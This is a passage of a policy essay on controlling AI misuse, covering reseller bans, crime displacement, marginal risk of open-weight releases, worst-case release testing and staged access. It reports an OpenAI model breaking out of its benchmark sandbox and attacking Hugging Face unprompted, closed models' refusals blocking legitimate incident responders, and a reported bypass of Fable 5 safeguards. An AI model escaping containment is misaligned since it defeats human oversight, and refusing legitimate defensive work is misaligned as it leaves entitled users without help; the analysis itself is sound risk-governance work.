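Resellers are a harder test of premise 4, because their customers are looking for access that the developer wants to deny them. Anthropic says that when it bans one of a reseller's accounts, a new one replaces it. For the network that ran 20,000 accounts at once, each account was only 0.005% of the total. Resellers also spread their requests across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, so no single closure can stop them.

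Their customers can also adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic has responded by tightening its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most often. That should make replacing a banned account slower and more expensive. The amount of misuse the bans have prevented is hard to estimate because Anthropic gave no figures for the traffic resellers lost while replacing banned accounts.

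### The record on ordinary crime

Critics of crime prevention have long made a similar complaint, that a burglar who meets a better lock will just go next door. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that tried to make particular crimes harder to commit. The evaluations allowed 574 separate checks for displacement and for its opposite, diffusion of benefit, in which crime also falls somewhere the project did not cover. It found displacement in 26% of the checks and diffusion in 27%.

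The 26% is the share of checks that found any displacement, not the share of crime that moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says that when displacement happens, it tends to be smaller than the project's gains. It also cautions that the percentages are only a general guide, since reviewers counted any evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion.

Crime moved to another place in 23% of the relevant checks, to another target in 33% and to another method in 22%, according to figures from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. A fraudster who changes chatbots still targets the same victims with a different tool, so the 22% figure is probably the closest match, though it comes from only 49 checks.

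There are good reasons to expect more displacement with AI. A burglar who moves to a new neighbourhood has to travel there and learn which houses are empty, whereas an AI user can open another website in seconds. Displacement online is also harder to detect. Researchers who study policing know roughly where to look. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, a later review by Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), examined areas near the ones that police had focused on. Somebody banned from an API could go to any deployer in the world, or to a private copy of an open model, where nobody tracks use.

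Still, the crime studies give us reason not to assume that everyone moves. Many people offend because it is convenient. That would fit the drop in Grok's images after X limited the feature to paying users, though some people who lost access may have continued in Grok's private app.

### What spammers could not easily replace

The spam trade is a closer comparison, because spammers also depend on a chain of online services. For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months. They also made more than 100 purchases of medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software to find out which companies the sellers relied on.

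A few companies dominated several parts of the chain. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the web addresses, and three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods. Some of these companies were much easier to replace than others, so shutting one out would not necessarily do great damage. A new web address cost less than a dollar, and sellers could get a thousand hijacked computers for between $5 and about $200, depending on where the computers were.

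Banks were harder to replace. Few would knowingly take this kind of business, and opening an account took days or weeks. Even middlemen who offered ready-made accounts needed at least five days and held back some of the seller's money in case of problems. Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for another four months and found only one new bank. Many sellers stayed with the same bank, and most of those who switched went to one the study had already identified.

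Nobody had cut the sellers off, so this did not test what happens when banks refuse to serve spammers. Three of the large pharmacy operations did move to the new bank at about the same time, so changing banks was possible. Levchenko and colleagues also expected that finding another bank would probably take a seller less time than it would take to persuade a foreign bank to drop that seller.

By the same standard, most AI integrators are easy to replace, because a new one can be running in 15 minutes. A reseller's individual accounts and the hardware for running an open model are even easier to replace.

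The developers of the best closed models are the hardest to replace, because there are only a handful of them and a misuser they all turn away has to settle for a less capable model. The big cloud platforms are probably the next hardest to replace, since a reseller that spreads its traffic across several of them needs at least some to keep accepting it. A ban by one company does little if the others don't know about it, so it helps that Anthropic shares technical details of the distillation campaigns with other AI labs and cloud providers.

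Hugging Face falls in between. Its takedowns mainly hinder casual misusers, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes. Another site could store the files cheaply but would have trouble attracting as many visitors. A new social network would have the same trouble. Somebody who wants to humiliate a woman with a fake picture can make it with many tools, but has far fewer ways to show it to everyone she knows.

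Resellers may share a weak point with spammers because they also have to collect money from customers. Finding out whether resellers depend on just a few payment companies would take a study like Levchenko and colleagues'.

### Marginal risk

A developer deciding whether to release a model faces a similar question about how much of the harm would happen anyway through substitutes. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines the marginal risk of open models as how much they increase the risk from deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technologies, such as web search. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the same idea to a single release, comparing its risk with the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose.

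Kapoor and colleagues estimate marginal risk by first specifying a threat, including who would carry it out and how. They then establish how much of that harm already occurs without open models and how people defend against it. Next, they look for evidence that open models make the harm worse and assess how easily defences could adapt. Finally, they state the uncertainties and assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

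Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two threats and judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images. People could already make these with Photoshop, but someone could adapt an open model to depict a particular person and then share that model with people who had no skill. They judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too.

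The second judgment dates from February 2024 and may be out of date. At the time, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that anyone had successfully used open models for this purpose, and they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. GLM-5.3, an open model, can now build complete exploits without human help, so a new estimate could easily be higher.

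A common argument for open releases is based on marginal risk. If people can already download an equally capable model, anyone denied the new one will use the old one, so withholding the new model disadvantages honest users and protects nobody. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* accepts that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right way to evaluate openness.

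The argument works if the existing model is a substitute. A closed model with the same test scores may not be, because its safeguards may stop a misuser from getting the same help. But Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since people have found ways around their safeguards. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear how much risk open models will add compared with closed ones.

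The answer can also change after release, for example when somebody fine-tunes the model, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends setting triggers for re-evaluation.

### How small additions accumulate

Suppose, using invented numbers, that open models contribute to 100 serious crimes a year, and that developers may release any model that would raise that number by no more than 10% compared with the models already available. If every new model uses up its allowance, the first raises the number to 110 and the second raises it to 121.

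| Releases | Crimes per year | Increase since the previous release | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 4 | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| 8 | 214 | 10% | 114% |

The number of crimes has more than doubled without anyone breaking the rule. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk, and calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open-weight release against the one before. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), citing work by Alaga and Chen, compares the danger to a frog not noticing the water heating up.

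The growth in the table is exponential because the rule uses percentages. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends measuring increases in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A limit of ten extra crimes per release would lead to 180 crimes after eight releases rather than 214, but the total would still rise with every release.

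Some releases add no risk, as a defender of marginal risk could point out, and eight such releases together would still add none. But it's very hard to establish that a release adds nothing. If the available tests can't detect an increase of less than about 10%, eight developers could each honestly report no measurable increase while the number of crimes doubled.

A better objection is that defences improve too. If banks, software companies and the police reduce these crimes by 10% after each release, the total after eight releases is about 92, slightly lower than at the start. So the total depends heavily on whether releases come faster than defences improve, and comparing each model only with its predecessor doesn't show this.

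Measuring every release against a fixed starting point would at least make the rise visible. Suppose developers could together add no more than 30% to the original 100 crimes. The first two releases would be allowed, but a third would bring the increase to 33% and break the limit. Its developer could fairly complain that the model added hardly more crime than the second one did. A fixed baseline also becomes harder to use over time, because crime changes for reasons unrelated to AI.

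*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that companies use different baselines. Some use an earlier state of the world, while others use their own previous model or their competitors' models. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework lets the company justify a deployment by its marginal risk relative to competitors. Those competitors may have justified their own releases in the same way. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies also consider models they only expect competitors to release, each may behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will.

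### A substitute that makes later bans useless

Even a release that adds no harm at first can do damage later. If the three-deployer example gains a second careless deployer that also lets through 60% of harmful attempts but has almost no ordinary customers, the total stays at about 7.8. The newcomer's marginal risk is close to zero because mobile misusers could already use an equally careless deployer.

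Before the newcomer arrived, however, closing the original small deployer would have prevented about six successes in every 100 attempts. Closing it now would prevent only about 0.5, because mobile misusers can switch to the newcomer. Closing only the newcomer would also prevent almost nothing. The total falls to 1.8 successes per 100 attempts only if both close, so while both are open, each can correctly say that nearly all the harm would happen without it.

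An estimate of marginal risk on the day of release leaves out this loss. The loss may be temporary if both deployers use the model through an API, because the developer can still cut them both off. If the newcomer runs an open-weight model on a private machine, the developer can't cut off access, and misusers can always fall back on that model.

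## Release decisions: planning for the worst plausible deployer

A developer that offers a model through an API can identify its worst deployer and cut off access, but one that publishes the weights has to work out beforehand what the worst deployer could do with them. A natural rule for deciding whether to publish is to judge the model as the worst plausible deployer would run it, rather than as the developer or a typical customer would.

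The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, adopts a version of this rule. Evaluators can judge a closed model by how it behaves with its refusals and monitoring in place. For an open-weight model, the framework recommends assessing the most that a well-resourced group could do with it after further training. Ordinary safety tests of the published version show only the least that someone could do with it.

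The worst plausible deployer is different from the worst conceivable one, which is perhaps a hostile government with unlimited money and thousands of scientists. A developer that planned for such a government could hardly publish anything, yet the government may gain little from the release because it could train its own model. Someone with no money, skill or equipment may also gain little. The people who gain most are probably in between. In its safety policy, for example, Google DeepMind expects AI to give the most help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to people with low to medium resources, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026).

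### Who counts as plausible

Developers' safety policies are often vague about who might misuse their models. For a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang collected twelve developers' descriptions of possible misusers. Magic, a start-up, was unusually specific about hacking. It described someone with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, who has three months and $1 million of computing. Other policies refer to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" people without defining those terms, and those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe misusers at all. At the time of the survey, major developers of open models such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly published nothing of this kind, although they can't correct a bad guess after release.

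Zhang proposes describing each possible misuser by six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers. The last column of this table applies the attributes to an invented extortion gang.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Invented gang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Uses existing apps | Makes breakthroughs in the field | Builds its own tools around a model |
| Knowledge of the harmful subject | None | Intuitive mastery | Can work and fix problems unaided |
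| Organisation | One person or a tiny group | Institution of 100 or more people | 12 to 30 people with defined roles |
| Equipment and access | What anyone can get | Large permanent facilities | Its own servers |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months | One to six months |

Evaluators can use a profile like this to decide what to test. Suppose a model completes a certain attack in 3% of independent attempts. An attacker with time for five attempts has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once, and one with time for a hundred has a 95% chance. If a developer reports only the 3%, readers can't tell how likely the gang is to succeed.

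Varying one attribute at a time can also identify people whom a general label would miss. Zhang gives the example of a small cell of homegrown extremists with little money or equipment but a lot of expertise and patience. Calling them "low-resourced" would be accurate but misleading, because it omits these strengths.

Of the six attributes, technical skill limits the misuse of open-weight models less than it seems to, because altered copies are free to download. Evaluators should assume that even an unskilled misuser has one, though they needn't assume that this person has a laboratory, since downloading a model doesn't provide money or equipment.

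Zhang's method classifies what people are able to do, so none of its six attributes covers intent. A release decision has to add it. Intent affects how long people persist, since a fraudster gives up when an attack costs more than it earns and a terrorist may not. It also affects how many people are worth worrying about, and a release can make a barely plausible deployer quite likely by giving more people the ability to do harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in a million would commit a particular atrocity if they could. If only 100,000 specialists are able to, the expected number of would-be attackers is 0.1, but if a model makes it possible for 50 million people with some scientific education, the number rises to 50.

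### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how capable a determined misuser could make it in biology and hacking. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in each field. OpenAI trained the biology version on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. It trained the hacking version on security puzzles in an environment where the model could write and run code.

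OpenAI then compared these versions with existing closed and open models. The versions did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below "High" capability in both areas. Compared with open models, gpt-oss may have added slightly to what people could already do in biology, but OpenAI judged that it did not advance the frontier much. These results contributed to the decision to publish.

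If even the deliberately dangerous version is less capable than a model that is below the High level, then an ordinary misuser's version should be too. And if other open models are almost as good, withholding this one would protect few people. This second argument is the marginal-risk argument, applied to the worst version of the new model instead of the published one.

This is a much better test than asking the finished model for something dangerous and recording that it refuses. OpenAI also has more computing power and expertise than nearly any criminal, so its version was probably better than most misusers could have made in 2025.

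The margins were small, though. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, according to Zhang, and the best open and closed models were all within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Two other open models, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, scored about the same as gpt-oss. On this test, the case for release therefore depended on o3 not being very dangerous and on the other open models already being available, rather than on gpt-oss being much weaker than the best closed model.

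The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that danger thresholds should be set at a lower level of capability for open models than for closed ones, because more people can modify an open model and nobody can monitor them. By that standard, it is less reassuring than it seems when an open model scores just under another model that is below a threshold.

The other difficulty is that a misuser in 2027 can use training methods and tools that OpenAI didn't have in 2025 on the same weights. According to Zhang, the machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe. OpenAI's result is good evidence of what its own staff could achieve with gpt-oss in the summer of 2025, but weaker evidence of what anyone will ever achieve with it.

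Open models have improved a great deal since then. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that they trail the closed frontier by six months to a year. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Forlini (2026) cites a report that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was on a par with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3, which can build complete exploits, followed two months later.

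Publishing a model as capable as gpt-oss today would add almost nothing, because much better ones are free to download. A competitive open model, however, would now have to be far more capable than gpt-oss. Such a model would pass OpenAI's comparison with other open models fairly easily, but it would be much harder to keep it under a fixed limit on dangerous capabilities.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

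On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it will make release decisions. The company remains committed to open weights, but it will decide separately whether to release a model through its website and API and whether to release the weights (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026).

The policy covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. According to 赵 (2026) in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, DeepSeek's evaluators ask three questions in each area: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available on that release route make the risk acceptable. The second question distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is inclined to. This distinction offers limited protection against a misuser who has the weights, because further training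 can change a model's inclinations.

DeepSeek tests every candidate for open release without its service-level safeguards. It then compares the candidate with the strongest open model and with leading closed models, and places it in one of three tiers.

| Tier | The model's capability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Pass the standard safety assessment |
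| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | Analyse how close the model comes to the red lines; apply safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; complete the tests without service-level safeguards and consider a phased release; get the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Show that the remaining risk is below the red lines by a margin that DeepSeek has documented internally; get the ethics committee's approval |

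The L2 conditions come from 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) confirms that the committee must approve both L2 and L3 releases. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), if the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability.

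TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) points out that DeepSeek rates each area separately and ignores overall rankings. This is sensible because someone who misuses a model chooses it for one task, and a model that is mediocre overall could still be the best one available for hacking. DeepSeek can't publish the weights for chemistry and hold them back for hacking, so the area with the highest tier in effect sets the conditions for the whole model.

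DeepSeek's test without service-level safeguards is less demanding than OpenAI's. According to 赵, DeepSeek turns off the protections around the model and reruns the tests. The trained refusals remain, whereas OpenAI set out to make its model dangerous. DeepSeek's test is closer to a careless deployer who downloads the weights and adds no filters, but the worst plausible deployer would use an altered copy.

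A model's tier also depends on what competitors have released. An L2 model becomes L1 if another company publishes a stronger one, though what a misuser could do with it stays the same. For example, DeepSeek could use the ordinary L1 procedure to publish a model slightly worse at hacking than GLM-5.3, even if that model could also build some working exploits. That is defensible if misusers would otherwise have used GLM-5.3, but the same reasoning, applied to many releases, lets small additions to risk build up. DeepSeek may have noticed the problem, because 程 reports that each risk estimate must record the release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one.

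The policy would probably not have held back DeepSeek's own recent work. Concordia AI found the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro less capable of harm than the best open and the best closed models in every area it tested, which suggests it would fall into tier L1. The stricter tiers would start to matter when DeepSeek's models catch up with the best ones.

Much depends on DeepSeek's own judgement. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on experts instead of numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full safety-margin analyses, so outsiders couldn't tell a wide margin from a narrow one. Its ethics committee has at least seven members from departments such as management, security, legal and product, and invites outside experts only when necessary. DeepSeek does require the teams that evaluate a model to be independent of those that release it, which should help. But in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*,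 刘 (2026) doubts that companies will always keep such promises when safety and commercial interests conflict.

DeepSeek soon took the document down. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) compared the page on the two days and found the document gone on December 4. DeepSeek may be revising it or may have had second thoughts about the policy, but the removal alone doesn't show which.

### Choices between open and closed

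If a model fails a worst-case test, the developer doesn't have to choose between free downloads and nothing. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sorts releases into three zones:

- In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights. The remaining risk has to be acceptable for altered copies too, including ones that somebody has trained for misuse.
- In the yellow zone, the developer can release in stages, give vetted researchers access, limit downloads to approved users, or offer an API while it decides about the weights.
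- In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

Unlike DeepSeek's tiers, these zones also account for society's ability to cope. If software companies have fixed the flaws that a model could exploit, a release that was too dangerous last year may be tolerable now. This gives developers a better reason to reconsider than a competitor publishing something similar. But society's ability to cope is much harder to measure, and the framework relies on an overall judgement with no formula.

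Some of the yellow options have their own weakest-link problem. Suppose a developer lets 200 approved organisations download the weights, and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance that at least one leaks them that year is about 63%, and a single leak would put copies beyond anyone's control. Giving the same organisations API access instead avoids this, but they lose the privacy of running the model themselves.

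A staged release can also postpone the hard decision about whether to publish the weights without changing it. The framework's example is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had already released in stages, first to security partners, then through the API, and finally as published weights. The early stages gave defenders a head start, but the worst plausible deployer also had the weights once they were published.

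Another option is to publish a less dangerous version. According to 观察者网, Alibaba and Tencent have both said they will reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Careful users would still get most of what they want, unless they need help defending a network.

### What the rule costs defenders

The case against planning for the worst deployer is that most deployers are nothing like the worst one. Withholding the weights hurts hospitals with private records, researchers who need to see inside the model, and security teams. Strict refusals in a closed model can hurt the same people, as they did when Hugging Face was investigating the July 2026 break-in.

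The intruding agent had carried out tens of thousands of automated actions and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The security team had to analyse more than 17,000 log entries containing real attack commands. The closed models' safeguards blocked the work because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", as Hugging Face put it (quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face defends agentic AI attack with Z.ai's GLM 5.2*). The team used the open model GLM-5.2 instead.

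Hugging Face's response also included replacing the affected credentials and notifying the police, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own infrastructure before an attack, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

Hugging Face did not yet know that the attacker was a model from OpenAI. The model had broken out of its test environment during a cybersecurity benchmark, and no human had directed the attack (Cloud Security Alliance, *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem*, 2026).

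The story quickly became an argument for open models. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle without trouble. Ng (2026), in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, agreed and compared a model to a hammer, whose effects depend more on the person using it than on its design. Ng accepts refusals for clearly criminal requests but would rather focus on responsible use than on making models safe. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Randolph Barr, security chief at Cequence Security, pointed out how unfair it was that the attacking agent had no usage restrictions while the people investigating it did.

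Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that attackers already use agents without guardrails and that open models are the fastest way to give defenders the same abilities. His position is unsurprising, since his company depends on open models, but the blocked requests were a real problem for a legitimate user.

The incident is good evidence that treating every user as the worst plausible one can deny someone help in an emergency. It is weaker evidence for publishing the weights of every model. The blocked requests went to closed models, and providers could prevent such blocks by verifying security teams in advance and loosening the safeguards for them. Hugging Face would still have needed a model it could run itself to keep its data in-house. But GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job, so the case doesn't show that defenders need open weights for the most dangerous model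 available.

We also can't judge from one successful defence whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. Hugging Face had good reason to publish its experience, but criminals who get useful help from GLM-5.2 are unlikely to report it.

Axios reported that the Trump administration was weighing a far stricter response at the time, a ban on open models. A ban would apply the worst-deployer rule to every model, including the many that even a skilled misuser could do little harm with.

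### One release under two rules

These disagreements are partly about facts and partly about how to decide when the facts are uncertain. Following a worst-case rule means choosing the option whose worst plausible outcome is least bad. Following an expected-value rule means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, adding up the results for each option, and choosing the option with the highest total.

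A hypothetical developer has a model that is good at finding software flaws. It already offers the model through an API and is considering publishing the weights. Publishing would bring $1 billion of extra benefits in each of the next two years to people who need to run the model themselves. There is a 1% chance that the weights would enable an attack costing $150 billion. If they do, some group will spend more than a year preparing the attack and then carry it out.

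The developer could also wait a year, find out whether the attack is possible, and publish only if it isn't. The table shows what each choice adds compared with offering only the API, in billions of dollars.

| Choice | Attack impossible (99%) | Attack possible (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publish now | +2 | −148 | +0.50 |
| Wait a year, publish if safe | +1 | 0 | +0.99 |

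If the only choices are to publish now or never, the two rules give different answers. The expected-value rule favours publishing because the $2 billion in benefits exceeds the expected harm of $1.5 billion. The worst-case rule forbids it because of the possible loss of $148 billion.

The worst-case rule would give the same answer if the chance of the attack were one in a million, as long as the developer still called the attack plausible. The expected harm would then be $150,000, and avoiding it would cost $2 billion. The decision therefore depends heavily on how unlikely an attack can be and still count as plausible. The expected-value rule has no such cut-off, but it needs a probability that nobody can measure well. In this example, publishing now is a good idea if the probability is 1%, but a bad one if it is 1.4%.

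The best choice also depends on how severe the attack would be. If it would cost $50 billion, publishing now has an expected value of $1.5 billion and is the best of the three choices, but at $300 billion the expected value of publishing now falls to minus $1 billion.

The rules tend to lead to the same decision when the potential harm is catastrophic. If an attack would cost $10 trillion, a one in 5,000 chance of it is enough to cancel the $2 billion of benefits. No current test could rule out a risk that small, so a developer using the expected-value rule would usually have to withhold the weights too. The rules differ most over moderate harms, where following the worst-case rule can mean forgoing large benefits to prevent minor damage. This is a reason to combine them, with a firm limit for catastrophes and a weighing of harms and benefits below it. DeepSeek's policy roughly does this,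 since it includes both red lines and consideration of defensive benefits.

Withholding can also lead to harm, which is Delangue's point. Suppose each year brings a 1% chance of a separate $50 billion attack that defenders could stop only with their own copy of the model. Counting this adds about $1 billion to the value of publishing now and half as much to the value of waiting, which makes the two about equal. A developer following the worst-case rule still would not publish now, because $148 billion is a bigger loss than $50 billion. Leaving such attacks out of the calculation makes withholding look safer than it is.

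Waiting is attractive in the original example only because the developer can't recall the weights. A developer that could recall them would publish now and withdraw the model after a year if the attack turned out to be possible, before anyone was ready to carry it out. That plan would have an expected value of $1.99 billion, twice that of waiting. Irreversibility therefore makes it worth delaying even a release that is better than no release.

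But the delay helps only if the developer learns from it. If a year of study would reveal the danger only half the time, the expected value of waiting falls to about $0.25 billion, less than that of publishing now. In this example, the developer needs at least a two-thirds chance of spotting the problem for waiting to be the better choice. Watching ordinary customers use the API may not give the developer that chance, because they use the model with its refusals and filters in place. Tests like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss are more likely to show what somebody could do without those safeguards.

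## Staged access: choosing who may deploy first

Staged access means offering a model first to a few organisations the developer trusts, then to successively wider groups, with checks between the stages. It keeps careless deployers out while the developer is still learning what harm the model could do if misused. It can also give potential victims of misuse some time to prepare.

### From GPT-2 to structured access

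OpenAI tried an early form of staged access in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company feared people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others by email and produce abusive social media posts. It published the smallest of four versions in February and held back the largest until November.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used those nine months. Four research institutions studied the model, and one of them looked at how extremists could misuse it. OpenAI also monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found no direct misuse, and the people it saw discussing misuse showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this monitoring gives weaker evidence about governments and skilled criminals,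 who are harder to observe.

OpenAI staged GPT-2's release by model size, and anyone could download each version once it was out. Developers now often keep the model the same and change who can use it. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, justifies this approach by noting that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool they can use. Under structured access, users can work with the tool, usually over the internet, but don't get the information needed to rebuild it. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

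Nobody can recall the information once it is out, and sharing only part of it doesn't work well either. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Shevlane points out that this made the chatbot useless to everyone except people who found a substitute for the missing code, who could then use all of it.

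### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of them, and ways to exploit many, without human help. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, and wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as they could first.

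Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing. The launch partners were the cloud providers AWS, Google and Microsoft, along with Apple, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the networking company Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, many in areas such as power, water and healthcare. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model.

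By then, outsiders had reportedly been using Mythos Preview too. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement. Someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor had reportedly helped. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed source and on documents. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

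Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment. It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond that environment. The date, the regular use and the contractor's role all rest on Bloomberg's report. The claim that the group still had access two weeks after it got in, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) repeats in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, also rests on that report.

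The Standard's *Anthropics Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users* (2026) reported that the group did not use the model for cybersecurity, and press coverage that week mentioned no attack. That is reassuring about this group, but Anthropic's controls did not ensure that only harmless groups got in. Other groups may also have had access. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, noted that the full extent of the access was still unclear. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online group could get in, China must have done so already. His claim is a guess, though a reasonable one.

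### More partners, more leaks

Lindner was not surprised by the leak, since thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and thought each addition to the group made a leak more likely. The formula for the probability of at least one success in several attempts shows how quickly this risk grows. This table uses invented leak rates and treats each partner's chance of leaking access in a year as independent of the others'.

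| Number of partners | Chance of at least one leak if each has a 1% chance | Chance of at least one leak if each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 33% | 4% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 400 | 98% | 33% |

A developer that wants ten times as many partners without raising the chance of a leak therefore needs each partner to be about a tenth as likely to leak. That is hard because the first partners are likely to have the best security.

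Real partners aren't independent. Many use the same cloud platforms and contractors, so one weakness could expose several at once. A list of partners can also leave out weak points. In the Mythos case, the environment belonged to one of Anthropic's own vendors, so even perfect security at every Glasswing partner might not have kept the group out.

### Leaked access and leaked weights

Access to a model on hosted machines leaked in April. There is no sign that anyone obtained the weights, so Anthropic could still close the accounts or environments involved. In 2022, Stability AI also began by offering a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), and nobody could get those copies back.

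If access is revocable, the expected harm from leaks depends on how long they last as well as how likely they are. With 40 partners, each with a 1% chance of a leak per year, a developer should expect 0.4 leaks a year. If each lasts two weeks, it should expect 5.6 days of unauthorised access a year. With 400 partners it should expect four leaks, but if it closes each within a day, the total is at most four days. So a larger programme that detects intruders quickly can be safer than a small one that doesn't.

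But revoking access doesn't take back what the model has already produced. Someone who used Mythos Preview for one afternoon to write a working exploit would still have it after losing the account.

On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but objected that the technique it had seen revealed only a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Access to both models later resumed, but the suspension had cut off careful users along with everyone else.

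### Opening the model to everyone

Fable 5, the general release that followed Glasswing, was three days old when the order came. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but it has additional classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for potential misuse. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt at distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity restrictions.

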